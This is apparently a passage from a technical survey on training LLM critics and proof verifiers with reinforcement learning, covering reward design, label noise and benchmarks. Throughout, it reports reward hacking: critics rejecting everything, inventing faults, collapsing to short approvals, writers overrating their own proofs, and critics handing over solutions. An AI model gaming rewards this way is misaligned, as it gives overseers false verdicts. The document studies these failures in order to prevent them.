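Critics also make the opposite mistake of objecting to steps that are terse but sound. In the audit by Petrov and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B wrongly rejected three solutions, and in two of them the solver had used the same reasoning several times without repeating it in full. For example, a solver might prove x² + y² ≥ 2xy from (x − y)² ≥ 0 and add that the same holds for the pairs y, z and z, x. A critic that calls this a gap is wrong, because the other two proofs would differ from the first only in their variable names.

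The third rejection is more defensible. A geometry problem had been reworded confusingly, and the solver correctly worked out which point was wrong. But the solver had to make an extra assumption to recover the original problem, and the critic rejected the solution because of that assumption.

Barkallah and colleagues try to distinguish objections by how much work a repair would take. Their critic must classify each fault as a gap that needs a substantial new argument, an omission that an expert would accept, or an incorrect justification that a small local change can fix. In another call, the model compares the objections with the original solution and discards those that don't apply.

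Removing this review and treating every objection as a real error gave worse results than having a single model read the original solution. Some objections were presumably pedantic, while others concerned faults introduced by rewriting the solution. The experiment doesn't show how common each kind was. The review also looked for errors that the earlier checks had missed, so removing it may have hurt the results in that way too.

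Making a critic stricter would help it catch omitted steps like those that gpt-oss-120B accepted, but would probably also make it reject more sound shortcuts. A critic often can't tell the two apart from the wording alone. "The same holds for the other pairs" is a sound shortcut for x² + y² ≥ 2xy, because the proof works for any two numbers. "The other orderings are similar" would be false for a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca², because swapping two letters reverses the inequality. A critic has to check that the omitted argument is the same before accepting the shortcut.

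## Training critics with reinforcement learning on verified labels

Most critics in the tests described so far were general models following a prompt, and they often accepted arguments with missing steps. Researchers can also train a model to critique. The model can learn by imitating good critiques, but someone has to write a sound explanation of each error. Reinforcement learning needs only a verified label for each solution, such as the number of the first wrong step. The model writes its own critiques, and training makes those whose verdict matches the label more likely.

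The full recipe has four steps, though some projects leave one out:

1. Collect solutions, some sound and some flawed.
2. Obtain a label for each solution or each of its steps.
3. Fine-tune the model on sample critiques, so that it learns the format and the habit of checking.
4. Have the model write several critiques of each solution, and reward those whose verdict matches the label.

The choice of solutions matters because a critic can learn shortcuts from them. For SCRIT, a training method from January 2025, Tang and colleagues had seven open models attempt 452,000 problems with known answers, then kept only the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. This makes it harder for the critic to guess a verdict from the problem alone.

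### Writing the sample critiques

A model that accepts flawed steps will write poor sample critiques. Tang and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so they gave it a correct solution to the same problem as a reference. The model first analysed the reference, then critiqued the other solution step by step, identified the first error and completed the solution correctly from there. The team then had the same model check the corrected solution without the reference, and kept the critique only if the model found no error.

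About 51% of the 665,000 critiques passed this check. The pass rate was 91.8% on grade-school problems but only 27.1% on olympiad problems, so the remaining data over-represent easy problems. The team fine-tuned the same model on 170,000 of the critiques that passed, with the reference removed from the input so that the trained critic would not need one. SCRIT does not use reinforcement learning.

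The model's average F1 on PRM800K and the four ProcessBench sets rose from 37.8% to 45.0% under the team's own scoring rule, which also requires a valid correction. Most of the gain came on easier problems, with F1 rising by 11.3 points on ProcessBench's grade-school set but by less than one point on PRM800K.

Tang and colleagues also tried other ways to write the samples. Critiques written without a reference gave an F1 of about 38.7%. Training the model on errors it had planted itself lowered its success rate at correcting solutions from 53.0% to 49.0%. The planted errors were mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, which prepared the critic poorly for real mistakes.

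The self-check filters out critiques that approve every step except the last, which they reject because its answer differs from the reference. With 10,000 training examples, removing the check lowered F1 from 40.2% to 37.2%. But the model doing the checking itself tends to approve flawed work, so some bad corrections presumably pass.

Another way to avoid critiques that work backwards from the human label is to hide the label from the model. *mathcompose*, a small public dataset, contains critiques that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote of PRM800K solutions without seeing their labels. It includes only the critiques whose step number matched the human label, about 77% of those written. This filter also removes the errors that the model can't find, which are the ones a new critic most needs to learn to find.

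*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used only about 4,500 sample critiques but put more work into each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued PRM800K solutions one step at a time, then wrote a second critique of each step that either tested the step in a different way or looked for a mistake in the first critique. The team kept a solution only if every second verdict matched the human label, and had the model merge the two critiques of each step into one. In the resulting data, the model missed 565 of 4,100 wrong steps in its first critique and caught them in its second, so the samples include examples of a critic correcting its own verdicts.

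Fine-tuning on these samples raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, from 34.1% to 54.1% across six test sets. But in *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that imitating other models' critiques worsened the reasoning of models that already reasoned at length, so they skipped this step and went straight to reinforcement learning.

### Group relative policy optimization

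Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It compares each critique with other critiques of the same solution. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r₈, critique i gets the normalized reward, or advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose a critic evaluates the flawed cosine solution eight times. The first error is in step 3, which uses a false identity. Each critique receives a reward of 1 if it identifies step 3 as the first error and 0 otherwise.

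| Verdict | Critiques | Reward | Normalized reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 3 is the first error | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| No error | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Step 2 is the first error | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Step 5 is the first error | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the normalized reward is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each of the two successful critiques and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each of the other six. Training then makes every token of the successful critiques more likely and every token of the others less likely. Every token in a critique gets the same normalized reward, whether it belongs to the decisive calculation or to an irrelevant remark.

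If seven of the eight critiques had named step 3, each would have received only +0.38, and the single failure would have received −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes on hard solutions and rare failures on easy ones. If all eight critiques earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. A critic that never finds a certain kind of error can't learn to find it from these rewards, which is one reason to fine-tune on sample critiques first.

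GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. For each token, let c be its new probability divided by its old one. The quantity to maximize is the average over all tokens of

min(cA, clip(c)A) − β · KL,

where clip(c) restricts c to a fixed range and the KL term penalizes drifting away from the original model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use a range of 0.8 to 1.26 and β = 0.001. If a token in a successful critique had a probability of 10%, there is no further benefit from raising it above 12.6% in the same update. In an unsuccessful critique, there is no further benefit from lowering it below 8%.

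### Step labels from people and from rollouts

After fine-tuning DeepCritic on the sample critiques, Yang, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. One version was trained on 40,700 solutions with human labels from PRM800K, and the other on 14,200 solutions labelled by rollouts, which test whether a model can still reach the known answer from each step.

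Their rule for rollouts is stricter than Math-Shepherd's. It marks a step as the first error if every completion from that step and all later steps fails, and more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeed. If no step meets these conditions, the team discards the flawed solution. This removes many ambiguous cases, but the rule would still miss the false identity in the earlier cosine example, where five of eight completions recover from it. It would either discard that solution or mark a later step.

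| Model | Average F1 on six test sets |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1% |
| After sample critiques | 54.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on rollout labels | 63.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on human labels | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 63.4% |

The critic trained on human labels did better, but it had almost three times as many labels, and they covered different problems. It led by 7.0 points on ProcessBench's MATH problems, the kind that PRM800K contains, but by only 0.1 points on the grade-school problems of MR-GSM8K. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the lead came from better labels.

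The last row shows a reasoning model of the same size that had no special training as a critic. It did as well as the version trained on rollout labels, so much of DeepCritic's gain may come from learning to think at length before judging.

Feedback from the trained critic also helped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times the critic's size. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the larger model solved 77.0% at first and 82.0% after revising the solutions that the critic rejected. With feedback from the untrained 7B model, it solved 76.2%.

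### Rewarding only the overall verdict

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a critic that learned to judge steps without step labels. The critic comments on each step and then judges the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if this final judgment matches the correctness of the final answer, plus a bonus for following the required format. The accuracy of its comments on individual steps does not affect the reward. A solver trains alongside the critic and is rewarded for right answers and for steps that the critic approves.

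The critic started from Qwen2.5-7B and reached an average F1 of 43.9% on ProcessBench. A prompted version of the same model scored 32.6%, so training on overall verdicts did give the critic some skill at finding errors. A process reward model of the same size, trained on the step labels in PRM800K, had already reached 56.5%. But that model started from a version of Qwen tuned for mathematics, so the step labels don't explain the whole gap.

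The team also tested the idea on the toy task of joining the last letters of several words, where a program can label every step. The critic's accuracy on steps rose along with its accuracy on whole solutions. This task suits the method unusually well because one wrong letter almost always makes the final string wrong. In ordinary mathematics, two errors can cancel, and training then rewards the critic for approving both.

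ProofVerifier extends verdict-only training to proofs. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so Yang, Wang and colleagues obtained labels from language models. They collected olympiad and Putnam proofs and had models write new ones, rephrase official solutions, or fill in key steps that the team had removed. DeepSeek-R1 judged each generated proof three times, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

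People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. Of the 30 combinations, 18 passed, and human verdicts in those 18 matched the labels 94.3% of the time on average. The training set, which also includes official solutions and some deliberately worthless proofs, has 20,904 proofs. Checking samples took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for checking everything.

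If all three models miss the same gap in a proof, they agree on the wrong label. The proof enters the training set as correct, and the new verifier learns to miss the gap too. The set also excludes proofs on which the models disagree, although these probably include many of the instructive cases.

On 238 human-graded proofs, training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The published breakdown for the smaller model implies that training raised the share of flawed proofs it rejects from 44% to about 57%, while the share of correct proofs it accepts stayed at about 90%.

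#### Two ways the training went wrong

ProofVerifier uses a close relative of GRPO, and Yang, Wang and colleagues found that critique length could derail its training. GRPO gives each critique the same total weight, so tokens in a short critique count for more. If a critic correctly accepts one proof in 200 tokens and correctly rejects another in 1,600, each token of the acceptance counts eight times as much as each token of the rejection. Early in training, the model tended to accept proofs in short critiques, and this weighting reinforced that tendency until its reasoning almost disappeared, even though the average reward still looked healthy.

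Giving every token equal weight had the opposite effect, and critiques grew long and repetitive. The team settled on a mixture. For critique i with length |oᵢ|, in a group of G critiques, the weight of each token is

wᵢ = 0.6 / (G|oᵢ|) + 0.4 / Σⱼ|oⱼ|.

A second problem was that some critiques repeated phrases or gave abrupt, unsupported verdicts, yet earned the full reward because the verdict was right. Once such text became common, training could collapse within 5 to 10 updates. The team added another language model that withheld the reward from visibly disordered critiques, without checking their mathematics. In one sample from training, it flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of critiques.

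### Step labels from a proof assistant

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the method behind LeanPRM-Bench to make training data, without human annotators. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier subset. As in the test, each sentence has a matching line of Lean. In a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t², for example, the model pairs the statement that (t − 1)² cannot be negative with

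`have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)`

This line names the claim h1 and justifies it with a library result about squares. If Lean rejects a line, the pipeline marks the paired sentence and every sentence after it as incorrect. The trained verifier reads only the sentences.

A line of Lean can fail even when the sentence it is paired with is true. One proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 when d divides n relies on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. Lean rejected the line paired with this fact because the line cited the library result in a form that the installed version did not accept. To catch such cases, a second model call takes Lean's error message, tries once to repair the syntax and classifies the failure as mathematical or not.

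#### How noisy the labels are

The team checked these decisions with two blind audits, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge. In the first, the judge read 99 whole proofs. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the pipeline had labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

In the second audit, the judge read 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. In the four classes that mostly reflect trouble with Lean, such as citing a library result wrongly, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound. The team therefore removed all proofs whose first error fell into those classes. It kept the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, although the judge found 43% of the steps in them sound.

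The final set has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Of these proofs, 6,370 are labelled correct and 4,264 incorrect. If the 43% rate held for all the proofs labelled incorrect, about 1,850 would have a sound step marked as the first error. This is a rough estimate, because the second audit did not cover the smaller mathematical classes and the judge comes from the same model family as the proofs.

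The noise is also uneven. Labels of "correct" seem reliable, but many labels of "incorrect" are doubtful, so the data should push a verifier towards rejecting sound steps. When a sound proof is mislabelled as incorrect, the verifier earns the reward only by objecting to a step that has nothing wrong with it.

Some real errors are too easy to spot because the proof's own text labels them as flaws. One proof needs, for every bound N, a number n larger than N, but it uses n = 1 and then describes this choice as the weak point of its argument. The team removed proofs whose flawed step contained phrases such as "does not follow", but the filter missed this one. A verifier could learn to detect such remarks without checking the mathematics.

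The source of a problem also helps predict whether its proof is labelled correct. About 75% of the proofs of NuminaMath problems are labelled incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, a collection of other formal statements. A verifier could do well just by recognizing the source, so the team repeated examples during training until each source had equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs.

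#### The reward

Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. On a flawed proof, the step score is R_c × R_i. On a correct proof, it is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

r = 0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, 0 if not).

In one six-step proof, steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2. Its overall verdict is right, so it earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, even though it missed the first error.

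Flagging steps 4, 5 and 6 would be just as far from the correct answer but would earn a higher reward, 0.825, because R_c would be 3/4 and R_i would be 1. When an error comes late in a proof, flagging too early therefore loses less reward than flagging too late by the same distance. The order reverses when the error comes near the beginning. This may have contributed to the early flags that the trained verifier raised on ProcessBench, along with the noisy labels and the stricter marking rule. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

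### The same recipe with different training data

To compare data sources, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 GRPO updates on their own data and, separately, on PRM800K. Each update used 64 proofs or solutions with eight responses to each. They trained a third version for the same number of updates to solve problems instead, with rewards for correct final answers.

| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench (all steps right) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench (first error) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
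| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2% | 37.1% | 74.3% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Solving problems | 48.3% | 33.6% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| PRM800K | 60.3% | 63.1% | 83.0% | 43.3% | 57.0% |
| Lean labels | 74.7% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 47.4% | 66.4% |

Training the model to solve problems made it better at that, as described earlier, but not at verifying solutions. Its score on LeanPRM-Bench hardly changed, and its other four scores fell. The gains in the last two rows therefore don't come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general.

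The Lean-trained verifier leads by 14 points on LeanPRM-Bench, but this is weak evidence for Lean labels because the benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the verifier's training data. A model trained on that data also learns the pipeline's conventions, such as labeling the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. The verifier's leads of more than 9 points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because people graded those proofs. Models trained on PRM800K have a similar advantage on ProcessBench, where the problems and solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

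Some of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from better formatting, because unreadable answers count as wrong. This affects the comparison between the two trained verifiers less.

The benefit was small when the verifier chose among 16 proofs of the same olympiad problem. Its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K version and 32.4% for a random choice. A larger model didn't help much either. After the same training, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.0% on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter version, and its ProcessBench score stayed at about 79%.

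This is the most careful comparison of training data so far, because the model, method and number of updates are the same. But PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers, while the Lean data contain proofs, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of practising on proofs. The missing experiment is to label one set of proofs in several ways, for example with Lean and with a language-model judge, and train a verifier on each version.

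### How the label sources compare

| Source of labels | What it labels | Works for proofs? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | Steps | Yes | Cost, and disagreement about gaps |
| Rollouts | Steps | No | Measure whether a model can recover from a step |
| Final answers | Whole solutions | No | Approve errors that cancel |
| Agreement among language models | Whole proofs, in ProofVerifier | Yes | Include mistakes that the models share |
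| Lean, with a model sorting the failures | Steps | Yes | Mark some sound steps as wrong |

Final answers can't be used to label proofs as sound or flawed, since both kinds end with the same statement. Rollouts don't work either, because a model can continue from any step and finish by asserting the theorem. Training a critic for proofs therefore requires a judgement of the argument itself, from a person, a language model or a proof assistant.

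Groups of process reward models can also supply step labels. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses ActPRM as training data, a set of 663,000 examples labelled this way that includes estimates of the models' uncertainty. Such labels cost little to produce, but they reflect whatever standard of correctness the process reward models learned.

The next table shows how much the starting model matters by comparing average F1 on the four ProcessBench sets before and after the full training. It omits SCRIT because SCRIT's scoring rule also requires a correction.

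| Critic or verifier | Starting model | Labels | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL Tango | Qwen2.5-7B | Final answers | 32.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rollouts | 32.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | People | 32.7% | 66.3% |
| LeanPRM | Qwen3-4B | Lean | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | Qwen3-4B | People | 74.3% | 83.0% |

Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with no critic training, scores higher than both versions of DeepCritic, which are larger and were trained as critics. The papers use different prompts, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points or more. A large gain over a weak starting model is therefore poor evidence that a method would improve a strong one.

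### What the reward leaves open

If most solutions in the training data are flawed, a critic can earn a high reward by rejecting everything. This happened in RL Tango, where the solver was usually wrong at first and the critic soon learned to label every solution incorrect. RL Tango corrected this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of how often each occurs. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one.

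Because LeanPRM's reward uses a product, a verifier that accepts every step of a flawed proof gets a step score of 0. But it earns the full reward on every correct proof, so it still averages 0.5 on a balanced set. A verifier that rejects every step earns nothing on a correct proof and at most 0.3 on a flawed one, unless the first step is wrong. Accepting everything is therefore the safer choice for a model that can't yet find errors.

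Rewarding the verdict also leaves the explanation unchecked. Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques of flawed nine-step solutions, finding the real error in 40 and guessing at random in the other 60. If the reward depends on a yes-or-no verdict about whether the solution has an error, about 30 of the guesses succeed, so 43% of the rewarded critiques are guesses. If the critic must name the wrong step or say that there is no error, about 6 guesses succeed, and guesses make up 13% of the rewarded critiques. Step labels make lucky guesses rarer, but GRPO still reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a critique that finds the real error.

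An example that Yang, Chen and colleagues use to show DeepCritic's strengths illustrates the problem. The task is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. A solution calls the first integer x and the sum y², derives 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper treats this step as the first error, and the trained critic also flags it, on the grounds that the claim is too strong because y only has to be even.

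The claim is true. Since x is even, 4x + 8 is a multiple of 8, and it equals (y − 2)(y + 2). These factors are even and differ by 4, so either both are multiples of 4 or neither is. If neither were, their product would not be a multiple of 8. For example, the smallest solution, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, gives y = 6 and the factors 4 and 8. An annotator could still fault the step for omitting this argument, but the critique rejects the claim itself because it doesn't use the fact that x is even. A reward based on the step number would still give this critique full marks.

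## Whether the critic's explanation is right

Mismatches between verdict and explanation, like DeepCritic's false objection to the step about y − 2 and y + 2, were also common in models from 2024. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote of solutions to 100 MATH problems. The model was right about whether the solution was correct in 81.3% of its critiques. But about a third of those critiques (26.0% of the total) explained the verdict poorly, either missing the real error or objecting to a step in a correct solution.

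Researchers have tried to test the critic's explanation by asking a second judge whether the reported faults are real, checking whether the critique helps a model repair the solution, or investigating whether the explanation reflects how the critic reached its verdict.

### A second judge

Shao and colleagues built a second judge into the training of DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a language model write and refine proofs, and had experts grade a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic lists the faults it finds in a proof and predicts the grade. If it predicts s′ and the experts gave s, its initial reward is

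R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. This reward takes no account of whether the listed faults are real.

The second judge, or meta-verifier, is also a language model. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the critique describes it accurately. Its score is 0 if none of the reported faults are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are. Even when all the faults are real, the score drops to 0.5 if the critique misstates something or gives a grade that doesn't match the faults it lists. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on critiques that experts had scored by these rules, then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

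Adding the meta-verifier to the reward changes the best policy when a proof probably contains an error that the critic can't find. Suppose 70% of such proofs deserve a 0 and the rest deserve a 1. Under the initial reward, inventing a fault and predicting 0 earns 0.7 on average, while reporting no fault and predicting 1 earns 0.3. If the meta-verifier accepts a share q of the invented faults, inventing one earns only 0.7q on average, which is less than 0.3 when the meta-verifier rejects more than 57% of them.

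The average meta-verifier score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the critic's grades stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence of better critiques than it seems, because the critic was trained to raise that score. Besides writing better critiques, it may have learned to report faults that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. New expert scores would distinguish between these two effects, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

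The average also includes critiques that report no faults, which the meta-verifier is instructed to accept even if the proof contains an obvious error. If 40% of the critiques reported no faults and all of these got full marks, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to 0.93. Meta-verification therefore tests for invented faults but not for missed ones. The predicted grade is the only safeguard against a missed fault, and it works only if the fault changes the grade, so a critic that finds one of two fatal errors in a proof still gets the full reward.

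The second judge's task is easier if the critique contains something concrete to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include a witness, such as a counterexample or a violated constraint, and counts the critique as valid only if a verifier with a limited budget upholds it. For the false cosine identity, θ = 30° is a witness, and the verifier only has to compare √3/2 with −√3/2. An objection that a proof skips too much has no witness, so the protocol puts it in a separate category for answers that a verifier can't check with reasonable effort.

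A second judge may also defer instead of checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the reasoning that judges and critics give for their verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking when the debaters gave it no consensus to rely on. When it saw opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it took shortcuts such as deferring to them, even when its verdict was right. A Qwen3.5 judge did its own checking for almost every correct verdict, so deference isn't inevitable. But a meta-verifier's approval adds little evidence if the model is only repeating the critic's claim.

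### A proof writer trained against the critic

Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs. The critic writes n critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier makes m assessments of each critique that reports a fault. A critique counts as valid if most of its assessments confirm it. The proof gets the lowest grade that any critique gave it if at least k valid critiques gave that grade. It gets a 1 if no critique that reports a fault is valid. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

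Running the critic repeatedly helps if it finds an error only occasionally. An error that it reports in 20% of attempts will appear in at least one of 16 critiques about 97% of the time. If it never detects that kind of error, the pipeline labels the proof correct and trains the next critic on the wrong label. These labels replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

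They then trained a proof writer, with the critic's grade as the reward. At first, when the writer had to assess its own proof as well, it tended to call the proof correct even if the critic easily found flaws. The final reward therefore includes a term for honest self-assessment:

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · M).

Here, s is the critic's grade for the proof, s′ is the writer's own grade, and M is the meta-verifier's score for the writer's self-assessment. The table shows some rewards when the format is correct and any faults the writer reports are real.

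| Critic's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting an error always earns more reward than hiding it, and fixing it earns the most. A model that can find errors in its own proof should therefore fix them before submitting it.

For the competition tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 critiques of each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, favoring those that reported faults, and wrote a new proof from each pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

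Human experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 IMO, 4 of the 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam contest. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own work.

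These results are stronger evidence for the critic than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because people did the final grading. A critic that mostly rewarded bad proofs could hardly have produced such a writer. But Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable writer without meta-verification, so the results don't show how much meta-verification contributed. They also don't show that every fault the critic listed was real, since a critique can contain some false objections and still lead to a better proof.

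### Whether the critique helps repair a solution

A critique that correctly explains an error should help someone fix it. Tang and colleagues, who also developed SCRIT, used this idea to score critiques in RealCritic. A model reads a solution, critiques it and writes a corrected version, and its score is the share of corrected versions with the right answer. RealCritic has 2,093 solutions from five mathematics sets and three multiple-choice science sets. About half are already correct, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%.

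The same model writes the critique and the correction, so the score partly measures how well that model solves problems. The table shows each model's average score next to its average when it solved the problems without seeing another model's solution.

| Model | Solving directly | Critiquing and correcting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 56.0% | 55.8% |
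| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct | 67.6% | 58.7% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the given solution and submitting their own. Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and wrote a check for it, but left it out of the final test because a human review of 100 critiques found that 98% followed the required procedure. However, a model can solve the problem afresh and present the result as a correction in the right format, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone.

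#### Training on repair

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used repair to train critics. A fixed model, the actor, solves a problem, reads the critic's feedback and tries again. The simplest reward is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. Critics trained with this reward became too cautious, learning to leave right answers alone but correcting few wrong ones. The 3-billion-parameter actor solved 66% of grade-school problems on its first attempt, so a critic that approved every answer would already earn an average reward of 0.66.

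Subtracting the first answer's score from the reward did not solve the problem. For a given solution, this lowers the reward of every critique by the same amount, so the same critique still earns the highest reward.

A third reward gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 otherwise. It made critics too aggressive. Suppose 66 of 100 first answers are right. A critic that approves them all earns 66 × 0.2 = 13.2. If it objects to them all, and the actor then fixes 10 wrong answers and spoils 20 right ones, accuracy falls from 66% to 56%, but the reward rises to 46 × 0.2 + 10 = 19.2.

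Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correctly judging the actor's first answer. The second adds a reward when the actor's second answer is correct, keeps the first-stage reward at a weight of 0.2, and penalizes drift from the first-stage critic. These are the results for 3-billion-parameter models on MATH.

| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Critic's verdicts correct |
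| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only repair | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Adding the verdict reward clearly improved verdicts, but the case for two separate stages is weaker. The second stage alone came within one point of the full method's final accuracy, and each stage adds as many as 500 training steps, so longer training may explain the difference. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an outside check that revealed whether the first answer was right. Their critic still led to more successful repairs than the others, which indicates that both its advice and its verdicts had improved.

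#### Repair without useful feedback

A solver may fix its answer just because someone told it to look again. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the model that receives criticism instead of the critic. The criticism came from templates that challenged the answer, asked for verification or expressed support, without saying anything about the subject. The reward depended on how the answer changed:

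| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The tests used questions with fixed answers in chemistry, biology and earth science. Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%. On the earth science questions, the trained model scored 38.8% before the criticism and 58.0% after it, though the criticism contained no information about the answer. Some of this gain comes from a separate model that reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one. For the 9-billion-parameter model, adding this separate model raised the average gain from 6.4 to 9.0 points.

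A repair test should compare a critic's feedback with a prompt that only asks the solver to reconsider. Otherwise, the test credits the critic with corrections that the solver could have made without an explanation.

ReCrit also shows why corrections and new mistakes need separate rewards. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the 9-billion-parameter model only for a correct final answer, criticism led it to change 3.9% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, for almost no net gain. Rewarding the four transitions separately changed these figures to 7.5% and 3.3%. However, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers, so a model could gain reward by getting its first answer wrong. Xu and colleagues applied most of the training to the second answer to change how the model responds to criticism, which probably also weakens this incentive.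 First-answer accuracy fell slightly for the smaller model but not for the larger one, so the incentive does not seem to have had much effect.

### Critics that hand over the solution

If the critic's reward depends on the solver's final answer, the most reliable feedback is a complete solution that the solver can copy. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a few hundred training steps in mathematics, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the solver could follow directly.

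Group relative policy optimization encourages critics to give away the solution because it scores each critique relative to the others in its group. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the same unfinished solution, and the solver tries to continue several times after each. A critique's reward is the fraction of those attempts that succeed. A critique containing the complete solution gets 1.0, two good hints get 0.6 each, and a misleading hint gets 0.2. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the normalized reward is +1.41 for the complete solution, 0 for each good hint, and −1.41 for the misleading hint. Training therefore does not reinforce the good hints.

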